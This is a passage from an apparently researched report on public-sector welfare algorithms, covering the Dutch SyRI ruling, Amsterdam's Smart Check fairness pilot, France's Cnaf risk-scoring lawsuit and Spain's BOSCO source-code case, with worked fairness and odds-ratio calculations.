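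The Dutch court then turned to *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about police retention of DNA profiles and fingerprints. In that case the European Court of Human Rights said that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". The Dutch judges acknowledged that the Netherlands claimed no such role and that DNA was a different matter, but they applied the principle anyway because people can hardly judge for themselves how a system like SyRI affects their private lives. That is a good reason, and it applies equally to a country that adopts a system others have used for years.

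Finally, the court asked whether the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The judges reviewed the safeguards the State cited.

| Safeguard the State relied on | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The decree lists every permitted category of data | It is hard to imagine personal data that the list excludes |
| Each participating body checks that its own data are necessary | Nobody independent reviews the combined files before a project starts |
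| A national steering group advises the minister | Its advice isn't binding, and its members have an interest in catching fraud |
| The inspectorate has validated the model and its indicators | Neither the law nor the State showed how |
| Analysts remove false hits | Their method isn't public, and people don't learn the result |
| Officials assessed the privacy risks of the law itself | They did so before the EU's 2018 data protection rules, and the State didn't explain why each project needed no assessment |

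The court concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The State had explained in outline how the points and the cut-off worked, but the judges needed a way to check this explanation, as would anyone contesting a report. The court declared that the SyRI provisions of the act and the decree had no binding effect.

### The argument that people would game the model

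The State said it kept the risk model secret because people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid them. Governments in many countries use this argument, and it has some force. For example, a claimant who lived elsewhere and knew that Waterproof looked for unusually low water use could have left a tap running.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for other indicators. The State said SyRI looked for contradictions between official records. A couple who claim benefits as two single people can remove one contradiction by registering at the same address, but then they will probably lose the extra money. Publishing the rule that detects this contradiction would therefore deter fraud more than help it. To the extent that SyRI compared facts, as the State said, the State had less need for secrecy.

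The risk that people would game the system also can't justify withholding everything from everyone. The State could have proposed publishing the results of validation tests, such as how many reports proved unfounded, which would teach a fraudster very little. It could also have proposed showing the indicators to an independent auditor, who wouldn't use them to cheat on benefits, or publishing the indicators while keeping the exact points and cut-off private. These options would still have protected the sensitive parts of the model.

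The court never decided whether disclosure would let people game the system. It called the secrecy "a deliberate choice of the State" and refused to count claims in the State's favour that it couldn't verify. Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed the ruling and wrote that the court was not persuaded that officials had to hide how the model worked, which goes slightly further than the judgment. The court said the law had to give insight into the model "or at least" contain other safeguards to make up for the lack of it, which leaves room for a secret model under strong independent supervision.

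The judges also refused to order the State to disclose the models from two projects. They said the claimants could seek them through an administrative court, and the legislation being unlawful didn't oblige the State to release them. The claimants had stopped SyRI without learning how it had scored anyone.

### What the court left open, and what Dutch law allows now

The court didn't find that SyRI had discriminated. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that searching poor areas more turns up more irregularities there, which confirms the areas' reputation. The court said that choosing such districts wasn't necessarily unlawful, but that the system might inadvertently make links based on low income or a migration background. Because the court couldn't see the model, it couldn't tell whether the State had dealt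 with this risk, and so it treated the risk as a further reason to require transparency.

The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, though they held that a report significantly affected the person concerned. They said risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Earlier Dutch rulings had accepted profiles that used limited data and objective criteria, and the court distinguished those cases from SyRI without criticising them.

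The government didn't appeal. The court had left in force the section of the act that lets the same public bodies exchange data to fight fraud, so they could keep doing that without SyRI. In 2024 parliament passed another law, in force since 2025, that gives four existing networks a legal basis for pooling personal data and in some cases analysing it automatically. The networks deal with matters such as organised crime and money laundering. The law adds committees to advise on legality, which SyRI lacked, but critics nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) includes the Netherlands in its account of a decade of harmful risk profiling, and argues that a "false veneer of objectivity" hides bias and erodes accountability.

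### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch voters had good reason to distrust such systems by the time Amsterdam tested its model on real applicants. The tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm unrelated to SyRI, and the government had resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

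Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes MIT Technology Review's account, says officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding a greater proportion of real errors. They hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed more to spare people from having to repay benefits later than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

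Smart Check's designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions to the risk score from each characteristic and sometimes from pairs of them. An official can see how much a person's assets or previous benefits raised the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. If an application scored above 0.56, the system sent it for investigation.

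The model learned from 3,400 past investigations that were unlike normal casework. Officials had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Those judgments were also partly subjective, as the city admitted, so the model could copy the officials' prejudices.

### Which kind of fair?

Officials had to define "fair" before they could test for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the city's original model that readers can use to compare four measures of fairness.

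| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of those it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the other. Amsterdam chose the third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

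A model generally can't satisfy all four measures at once. The figures imply that officials considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this comparison worth investigating. If the model had met the city's measure exactly, for example by wrongly flagging 10% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 19% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (10 of every 53) and 25% of the non-Dutch ones (10 of every 40).

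10 ÷ 53 = 19% of blameless Dutch applicants

10 ÷ 40 = 25% of blameless non-Dutch applicants

A blameless foreigner would still run a greater risk than a blameless Dutch citizen. The city's definition was reasonable, but so was the alternative that would have shown this difference, and choosing between them is a political judgment. Some of the gap between 47% and 60% might also have arisen because officials had judged foreigners more harshly, which none of the four measures can detect.

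### The tests before and during the pilot

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of earlier applications. Officials reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city had checked its caseworkers for bias too, and found that they were instead biased against women and Dutch citizens.

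The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality whom officials had found worth investigating and more to those with nothing to investigate. It did the opposite for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between being worth investigating and circumstances common among migrants. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in an internal test. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and that the change widened this gap.

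The pilot ran from spring to summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. According to Lighthouse, it also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding the cases that warranted it.

Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more positive account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is better supported, because it published its code and the figures behind its conclusions. But those figures came from the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse also notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so there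 were no parallel human choices to compare it with. With so few applications, part of the new bias might have been chance, so "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis.

Investigations increased because the cut-off was too low for a population in which far fewer people were worth investigating than in the training data. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but has no such simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

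### What the city told the people who could object

In late 2021, the Smart Check team described the model's purpose, data and bias analysis to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The team answered questions, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The designers removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the project.

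The elected city council, which could have stopped the project, learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. By then, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council when they should have been asking it.

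Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that Amsterdam immediately handed over everything the newsroom requested, whereas the newsroom had spent months or years trying to get similar material from other agencies. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. That arrangement would have met much of the Hague court's objection to SyRI, since it lets outsiders check a model's results without seeing anyone's file. It also suggests that Amsterdam didn't consider the risk of applicants gaming the model a serious obstacle to disclosure, although the pilot was too short to show whether they would have tried.

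### Why Amsterdam dropped it

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. It could continue only if the team could be certain that the model didn't discriminate, and they couldn't. Groot Wassink later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him if the algorithm had proved heavily biased. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another year. Members of two parties asked for a technical briefing on the evaluation, and in April 2024 the council agreed to end the project. It had cost an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

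Earlier that November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended stopping. He thought correcting for nationality couldn't guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women in particular areas, and each new correction would leave other groups unprotected. He also considered it illegitimate to judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, no matter how much the system was tested.

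Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, gave the best reply, which was that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had shown to be biased and had made no comparable effort to correct them. De Zwart's first objection applies to caseworkers too, since they also form impressions from past cases. But a caseworker's bias affects only the applicants that person sees, while the model would have screened every application in the city. The comparison would be easier if Amsterdam had published its promised report on human bias, which it had postponed several times by 2025.

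### Did the labels weaken oversight?

Officials told parliament that SyRI's analysis was anonymous. This was true while the software was scoring coded records, but the foundation that processed the data then restored the names of everyone the model flagged, who had the most reason to want anonymity. Parliament passed the bill with little scrutiny, but there is no record of members relying on the word "anonymous", and cracking down on benefit fraud was popular enough at the time to explain the vote. The government did more obvious damage to oversight by issuing the list of data late, because members approved the system before they could see how much information it would use.

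In court the State described SyRI as using "objective criteria", a "simple decision tree" and a validated model, but did not provide the evidence to support these descriptions. The State's secrecy, rather than its wording, kept the judges from learning more. Its wording came closest to deflecting scrutiny when the judges relied on a minister's assurance to parliament in accepting that SyRI used no deep learning. This did not affect the result, because the court went on to examine what the law permitted and struck the law down.

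Amsterdam's claims that Smart Check was transparent and explainable were largely true, and the city backed them with code and documents. The claim that it was fair was true only before the pilot, on one measure and for the groups the team had corrected for. The label doesn't seem to have stopped the city council from scrutinising the project, since members criticised it and got a technical briefing when they asked for one. The council was involved late because of how officials scheduled its involvement. But IJmker worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all, and experts' approvals may well have made those questions seem less urgent to officials.

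The Participation Council was also not swayed by the assurances, and advised against the project. The city council abolished it in January 2024. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says that an evaluation found the participation system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. The rules for its successor, from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), bar former Participation Council members from joining. Open Research Amsterdam lists the Participation Council's contribution to Smart Check as "valuable input", without mentioning there that it had advised stopping the project.

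The model's entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, is more misleading. The version last changed in September 2025 marks the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than the existing method and selects cases better than staff do. The entry doesn't report the result of the pilot, so a council member in another city who was considering a similar model could conclude from it that Amsterdam's had worked.

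## France: a published code, a secret code and the family benefits risk score

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, gives about 13.8 million households a risk score every month and has used successive versions of its model for more than a decade. It oversees 101 local offices, which pay family allowances, housing aid, a minimum income known as the RSA and an activity bonus that tops up low wages. On 15 January 2026, while a lawsuit over the scoring was still before the Conseil d'État, Cnaf published the code of its newest model.

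### How the score selects files

Recipients declare their income, work and household to the local office, and many make mistakes because the rules are complicated. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the technical note that accompanied the code, counts 31.5 million checks in 2024. Computers did 92% of them by comparing records with those of other bodies, such as the employment service. Staff did the rest, about 2.5 million by asking for documents and 91,000 in person. The score prompted 166,000 of the staff checks.

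1. Each month the software gives every household a score between 0 and 1. This is its estimate of the probability that the household has received at least 600 euros too much over at least six months.
2. Each local office receives a list of files in descending order of score. According to the agency, officers don't see the scores themselves.
3. An officer chooses files from the list, taking account of other information and of the day's travel. The officer must leave a minimum gap between two such checks on the same household. The gap was 12 or 18 months and rose to 24 in March 2026.
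4. The officer asks for documents or meets the recipient, and can go back over two years of payments, or further in cases of fraud.

A check can also reveal that the office owes the household money, but the model targets only overpayments. The agency says this is because, without a check, 90% of underpayments disappear within two years, compared with 40% of overpayments.

The press kit for the new model says twice that the model prompts under 1% of checks. This is true, but nearly all checks are automatic comparisons that involve no officer. The technical note puts the model's share of in-person checks at 46%. (The note's figures don't quite fit together, since it also says that a third of the 166,000 checks the model prompted were in person, which would be about 60% of all in-person checks.) According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' brief of December 2025,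 officers who visit a home can read any document there and question the neighbours, and may count the toothbrushes.

The number of checks based on the score fell by about a third between 2021 and 2024. It will probably rise again, because the agency plans to move staff to these checks from others that are no longer needed now that it fills in many income declarations itself.

### What an odds ratio is

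The model uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Its designers took 12,000 files that officials had chosen at random and checked in full, and 18% contained the kind of overpayment they were looking for. They then estimated how much each circumstance raised or lowered the chance of such an overpayment, other things being equal. Random files are a better basis than Amsterdam had, because they don't reflect officials' earlier suspicions.

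The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% means odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio is the number by which a circumstance multiplies the odds. The code stores the natural logarithm of each odds ratio, called a coefficient, so the program can add coefficients instead of multiplying odds ratios.

For example, households that received more than 250 euros a month in activity bonus have an odds ratio of 2.7 compared with households that received none, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.99. If a household would otherwise have a 10% probability of a serious overpayment, the bonus raises it to about 23%.

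0.11 × 2.7 = 0.30

0.30 ÷ (1 + 0.30) = 23%

The table continues the calculation for a hypothetical low-paid parent. It uses the published odds ratios for periods before the agency began filling in income declarations, but the 10% starting point is an assumption, and the example leaves out the other variables.

| Circumstance | Odds ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.11 | 10% |
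| Activity bonus above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Total benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Quarterly declarations that ask about child maintenance | 1.9 | 0.86 | 46% |
| A child who is a student | 1.5 | 1.28 | 56% |

Multiplying the 10% probability by the same four numbers would give 115%, which is impossible. The technical note makes this mistake when it says that a variable with an odds ratio of 2.9 multiplies the score by 2.9. That variable would raise a score of 0.5 to 0.74, not 1.45.

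For now, the agency combines two models. One covers the months before the agency began filling in declarations, which it did in March 2025 in most of France, and the other covers later months. In January 2026 the second model accounted for about 10 of the 24 months behind a typical score, and by March 2027 it will account for all of them.

### What the agency published in January 2026

The agency released four programs and a table of every variable with its odds ratio. Anyone who knows a household's circumstances can now work out its score, but outsiders can't check how often the model is right because they don't have the 12,000 files. The agency told its ethics committee that the new model had performed better than the old one in tests, but neither the minutes nor the technical note gives figures.

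Cnaf's documents support much of the claimants' account of what the agency left out. Its press kit offers code only for the 2026 model and doesn't mention the lawsuit. Its technical note says that the previous model dated from 2018, used data from October 2015 to March 2017 and ran in the local offices from late 2019, but gives none of its coefficients. In 2023 the agency had sent La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, part of the code of earlier versions. The claimants also had a technical manual for the 2018 model but still didn't know its odds ratios, although the model had produced the scores for six years.

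The agency doesn't appear to have published its court brief of 20 January, so this account relies on the description in La Quadrature du Net's reply. That description is second-hand, but the claimants were writing to judges who had the brief in front of them. They say the agency defended the secrecy of the "current version" and did not mention the publication five days earlier. The agency's lawyers may have meant the 2018 model, which they had been defending since early 2025. Even so, it is hard to see what harm releasing the old code could do once the new code was public, since both models are meant to detect the same kind of overpayment and, as the agency confirmed to its ethics committee, give high scores to much the same groups.

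The claimants' complaint that the agency hadn't answered their request for the 2018 model is weaker than it sounds, because they complained on the same day they made the request. A slightly reworded version of their brief, published by La Quadrature du Net (2026), gives the date of the request as 28 January.

The press kit says that the model excludes data on "behaviour", such as how often someone contacts the office or logs in to its website, but the technical note describes an exception. The second model raises the score of a household that has corrected its pre-filled income downwards at least twice, by more than 150 euros on average, if a specialist unit hasn't examined the corrections. This is the variable with the odds ratio of 2.9. The agency told its committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, and 48% of the sampled files in this group did contain a serious overpayment.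 But the variable also raises the score of people who make these corrections because their employer reported the wrong wage.

### Who gets the highest scores

In October 2025 the agency's statistics directorate gave the ethics committee a study called *Les personas*, which compared the households in the top 5% of scores with all recipients. The committee first met in March 2025 and includes independent experts, agency staff, board members and representatives of user groups. Two of its members come from organisations that are suing the agency. The claimants obtained the study through organisations on the committee and filed it with the Conseil d'État in December, to the agency's surprise.

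According to the claimants' summary, recipients of the minimum income and the activity bonus make up a larger share of the top scores than of all benefit recipients, as do unemployed people, people earning less than the minimum wage, single parents (especially mothers) and households with a member from outside the EU. The model does not use sex or nationality.

The most detailed figures are for single-parent families and come from Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the notes of a working group of committee members and staff. About 31% of these families have a serious overpayment, compared with 18% of all recipients, and they account for 27% of serious overpayments. These figures imply that single-parent families are about 16% of recipients.

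0.27 × 0.18 ÷ 0.31 = 16%

| Among | Share who are single-parent families |
|---|---|
| All recipient households | about 16% |
| Households with a serious overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, 2018 model | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model for recent months | 40% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

No variable directly identifies single parents, but they tend to receive several benefits that depend on income, and the odds ratios for those benefits add up in their scores.

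These figures don't prove that the model is wrong about single parents, because any method that ranks people by risk will concentrate a higher-risk group at the top of the list. The more useful test is whether single parents with high scores have overpayments as often as other people with the same scores. If they do, the model ranks them correctly, and the objection is to checking people according to their risk at all. Amsterdam's designers faced the same kind of choice between measures of fairness. Neither the technical note nor the committee's papers include a comparison of overpayment rates between single parents and others with the same scores.

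According to the claimants, the agency told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. They reply that the statistics directorate covered all recipients in 2024, so sampling error can't explain the result. The working group recorded that the great majority of the files checked come from the top 5% of scores, although a high score doesn't necessarily lead to a check and officers' choices might change who gets checked. The study also covered the checks that the model prompted in 2024, and the claimants say that the proportions were about the same for most groups.

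Cnaf gave its ethics committee a better answer at the October meeting, according to the minutes, *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). It described over-representation as a statistical finding, not a value judgement, and attributed it to the benefit rules. The published sample supports this explanation. About 26% of households earning less than 0.4 times the minimum wage had a serious overpayment, compared with 15% of those with no income and 4% of those earning at least twice the minimum wage. People whose low pay changes from month to month have the most to declare, and their benefits change with their pay.

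French anti-discrimination law covers economic vulnerability as well as sex, nationality and family situation. A practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and its means are necessary and appropriate. Once the claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must justify the practice. The agency argues that this rule doesn't apply because no identified victim is suing. The claimants cite the EU Court of Justice's 2008 ruling in *Feryn*, in which an equality body sued a Belgian firm whose director had said publicly that it wouldn't hire immigrants. According to the working group's notes, the agency must show that its models don't discriminate.

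The Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman for rights, told the court in October 2025 that the agency had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate. The ombudsman accepted that managing public money well and fighting fraud were legitimate aims, but found too little information to establish that the extra checks were justified. Checking people at random, the obvious alternative, would find a serious overpayment in about 18% of files. The agency plans to compare the new model with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most money. If it had published such a comparison for the 2018 model, the judges would have much better evidence on whether the extra checks were necessary.

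### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation allows automated decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The agency says in its press kit that the decision to check someone "remains human", which would put that decision outside Article 22.

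The Court of Justice complicated this defence in December 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a score is itself the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court answered that this would leave the applicant without protection, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

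The outcome of the French case may depend on how heavily a decision must rely on the score. De Cooman's summary of the ruling describes a lender that relies on the score exclusively or almost exclusively, but the judgment's French text refers to a decision that depends on it "de manière déterminante" (decisively), which seems to be a somewhat lower threshold. The agency gave the Conseil d'État figures on how often high scores lead to a check, which the claimants reproduce.

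| Score | Households checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

The agency says officers must be exercising judgment, because they didn't check 37% of the households with the highest scores. The claimants reply that the chance of a check rises with the score and that a score can be decisive without leading to a check every time. They add that the figures understate the score's influence because they mix different kinds of check and combine local offices with different cut-offs.

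The working group drew the same conclusion from the 37% as the agency did. But in its notes it also recorded that officers check almost all households in the top 1% of scores, and it warned of a "real risk" that a court would treat the score as an automated decision under *SCHUFA*. The minimum gap between checks may explain part of the discrepancy. If officers passed over some of the 37% because they had checked those households too recently, they were applying a rule rather than exercising judgment.

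The two sides also disagree about how much a check affects people. The agency told the court that a check "simply" obliges the recipient to answer the officer's requests. The Défenseur des droits rejected this, saying checks cause anxiety, intrude on private life and can make recipients feel under suspicion. A check does differ from a refused loan, because it only opens an inquiry, and an official decides afterwards whether the household has to repay anything. The protection gap that worried the Court of Justice is also narrower here. Cnaf and the local offices are separate bodies, but they belong to the same public service, and that service could explain both the score and the check.

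French law allows automated administrative decisions on certain conditions, including that the administration tells the person about the processing and can explain it in detail. The claimants argue that the agency can't rely on these rules because the score is a decision as EU law defines it, but not an administrative decision under French law. If the judges agree on both points, the scoring may lack a legal basis even if the agency publishes the code.

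In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

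By that standard, the French code would fall short on its own, but the agency could easily use it to produce an adequate explanation. It could tell the invented parent in the table, for example, that an activity bonus below 150 euros would have lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.36. It couldn't explain a 2018 score this way without revealing something about the old model. Recipients have a right to such an explanation only if the score counts as an automated decision, so the assurance that a human decides affects both what they can learn and whether the scoring is lawful.

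France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announces in *Décisions automatisées* that it has fined Uber nearly 825 million euros under the rules on automated decisions. The CNIL authorised the family benefits scoring in 2010 and is now involved in the Conseil d'État proceedings alongside the Défenseur des droits.

### What members of parliament asked

Forteza asked about the notice that people should receive under the 2016 law, an "explicit mention" of the algorithm. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void. Her question covers algorithms that only contribute to a decision, so replying that a human makes the final choice wouldn't answer it. Recipients would also learn from the notice whether the score played a part in their own case, which they can't learn from the published code.

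In 2026 deputies heard about the score again, though at most as a side issue, in an inquiry into France's digital dependence. An expert told the Assemblée nationale that systems which predict outcomes from past cases cause the most debate, and cited the agency's targeting algorithm as an example. On 25 March the inquiry's members questioned three of the claimant organisations about data protection, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026). One speaker, Maryse Artiguelong of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, also sits on the agency's ethics committee.

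### How publication helped the claimants

Within two weeks of the release, the claimants had used the odds ratios to add a fallback claim. Their main case challenges the agency's refusal in September 2024 to abandon the scoring, which then used the 2018 model. If the judges reject that case, the claimants ask them to repeal the scoring decision from January 2026, arguing that the new model also discriminates. If claimants can show how a replacement model works, a court can't easily treat the dispute as over just because the old model is no longer in use.

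The claimants point out, for instance, that the new model raises the score of a household with a partner who doesn't work or a child over 19. The agency replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The claimants' answer is convincing, because using someone's family situation to calculate a payment doesn't disadvantage them in the way that using it to select them for a check does. The agency must still show that the difference in treatment is justified, and it has explained each variable. It says, for example, that children over 19 more often start earning, and parents may forget to declare the income.

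Publication also makes weak arguments easier to spot. The claimants argue that the child maintenance variable discriminates by family situation. But the odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declare they receive maintenance and for those that declare they receive none, and the second group is half the sample. The variable seems mainly to separate households that file quarterly declarations from those that don't. Filing may still be a sign of poverty, but it doesn't single out separated parents.

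The published code covers only one of the ways people are selected for a check. La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit in November 2026 over several thousand checks a year that local offices carry out at the request of the police, who don't have to give reasons. Someone selected this way would learn nothing about their selection from the odds ratios.

Ten more organisations have joined the original 15, and the coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the group expected a hearing that spring. By early December 2026 the Conseil d'État did not appear to have ruled in case 498440 or referred it.

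### Applying the four questions

The agency told the press and the public that it was being transparent. This was true of the model in use from January 2026 but not of the one that the judges had been asked to review. The agency also published code that others could test, which gave the Conseil d'État more evidence than it had before. The claim of transparency has therefore not deflected oversight so far. It could still do so if the judges decided that the new publication made it unnecessary to see the 2018 model, which they have the power to order the agency to produce.

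The word "ethical" has legal significance in the agency's documents. The technical note gives the ethical review as one reason why the model's methods are "appropriate", which is part of the legal test for discrimination. Edelman's research found that American judges gave employers credit for similar internal structures. But the French ombudsman was not satisfied, even though the committee had been meeting for seven months.

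The committee has also been of some use to the agency's critics. Its members praised the agency's openness in October 2025 and then asked about indirect discrimination and the number of checks. The minutes record the agency's reply that the model accounted for 5% of checks on documents, but they don't give its much larger share of checks in person. The working group asked for both figures in November, and the technical note gave them in January. The agency's partial answer delayed the committee, which can only advise, by a few months at most.

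The assurance that a human decides is the most likely to affect the outcome. The agency gave it directly to the court with supporting figures, so the judges can test it. It is accurate in that officers choose from a list, but it gives little information about how often they depart from the list's order. If the judges accepted the assurance because 37% of high-scoring households went unchecked, without asking why, it would have weakened their scrutiny. The agency could help them by reporting how many of those households an officer had considered and passed over, and how many could not be selected because of a recent check.

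## Spain: the Supreme Court orders release of the BOSCO source code

Spain's government refused for seven years to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity. Two courts accepted its reasons, including that secrecy kept the system safe. The Supreme Court overruled them in judgment 1119/2025 of 11 September 2025 and ordered the government to give the code to Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public bodies. France's benefits agency published its newest code, which is much more complex than BOSCO's, without a court order.

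### How BOSCO decides who gets the discount

The discount, known as the *bono social*, takes 35% off the energy charge for households classed as vulnerable and 50% for those classed as severely vulnerable. Most recipients qualify because their income is below a limit, which rises with household size and with circumstances such as disability, single parenthood or a history of gender violence. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and people on the minimum retirement or permanent disability pension.

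According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the energy ministry launched BOSCO in November 2017 so that electricity suppliers could check these conditions without seeing applicants' sensitive data.

1. The household applies to its supplier, and everyone in it over 14 normally has to consent to the checks.
2. The supplier enters the household's details in BOSCO.
3. BOSCO compares them with official records, including tax and social security data, and applies fixed rules. It uses no machine learning.
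4. BOSCO reports that the household qualifies, that it doesn't, or that the check was impossible.
5. The supplier has to follow the result and passes it on to the household.

BOSCO gives a reason only when it can't complete the check. This protects customers' privacy, since the supplier doesn't need to know why someone failed, but the ministry gave households no other way to find out. Someone who disagrees with a refusal can complain to the consumer services but won't know which condition they supposedly failed.

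### An error that Civio found without the code

In 2019 Civio obtained a description of how BOSCO was meant to work and a set of test cases. Civio compared them with the legal criteria and found that the program was excluding people who were entitled to the discount.

One error affected large families. For example, a couple with three children might apply for the 35% discount without their 16-year-old's signature on the consent form. The missing signature shouldn't matter, because large families qualify for that discount whatever their income, and the ministerial order requires the usual checks on them only for the 50% discount, which depends on income. Civio found that BOSCO required the consent anyway, so such a family could miss out on the discount.

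The program also refused widows who were entitled to the discount. Widows' pensions aren't among those that qualify automatically, so a widow would usually have to qualify through low income.

Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million people received the discount in 2019, out of 5.5 million who might have been eligible. The previous government had expected 2.5 million recipients. Civio blamed the complicated procedure, faulty software and lack of information about refusals, but couldn't say how much each contributed. In September 2026 CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico* reported that more than half of the entitled households still didn't receive the discount. Many may never have applied, and BOSCO's code wouldn't show that.

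### How the government kept the code secret

In September 2018, Civio asked for the technical specification, the test results, the source code of the version then in use, and any other document that would explain how BOSCO worked. The ministry didn't reply, which counted as a refusal, and Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's equivalent of an information commission.

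The ministry told the council that disclosure would endanger national and public security. It also argued that a program wasn't "public information", and that anyone who had the code could copy the state's intellectual property. It said it had considered a partial release and found it impossible.

In February 2019 the council rejected the security grounds because the ministry had cited them without explaining why they applied. It ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code, which it said was protected by copyright in much the same way as a literary work.

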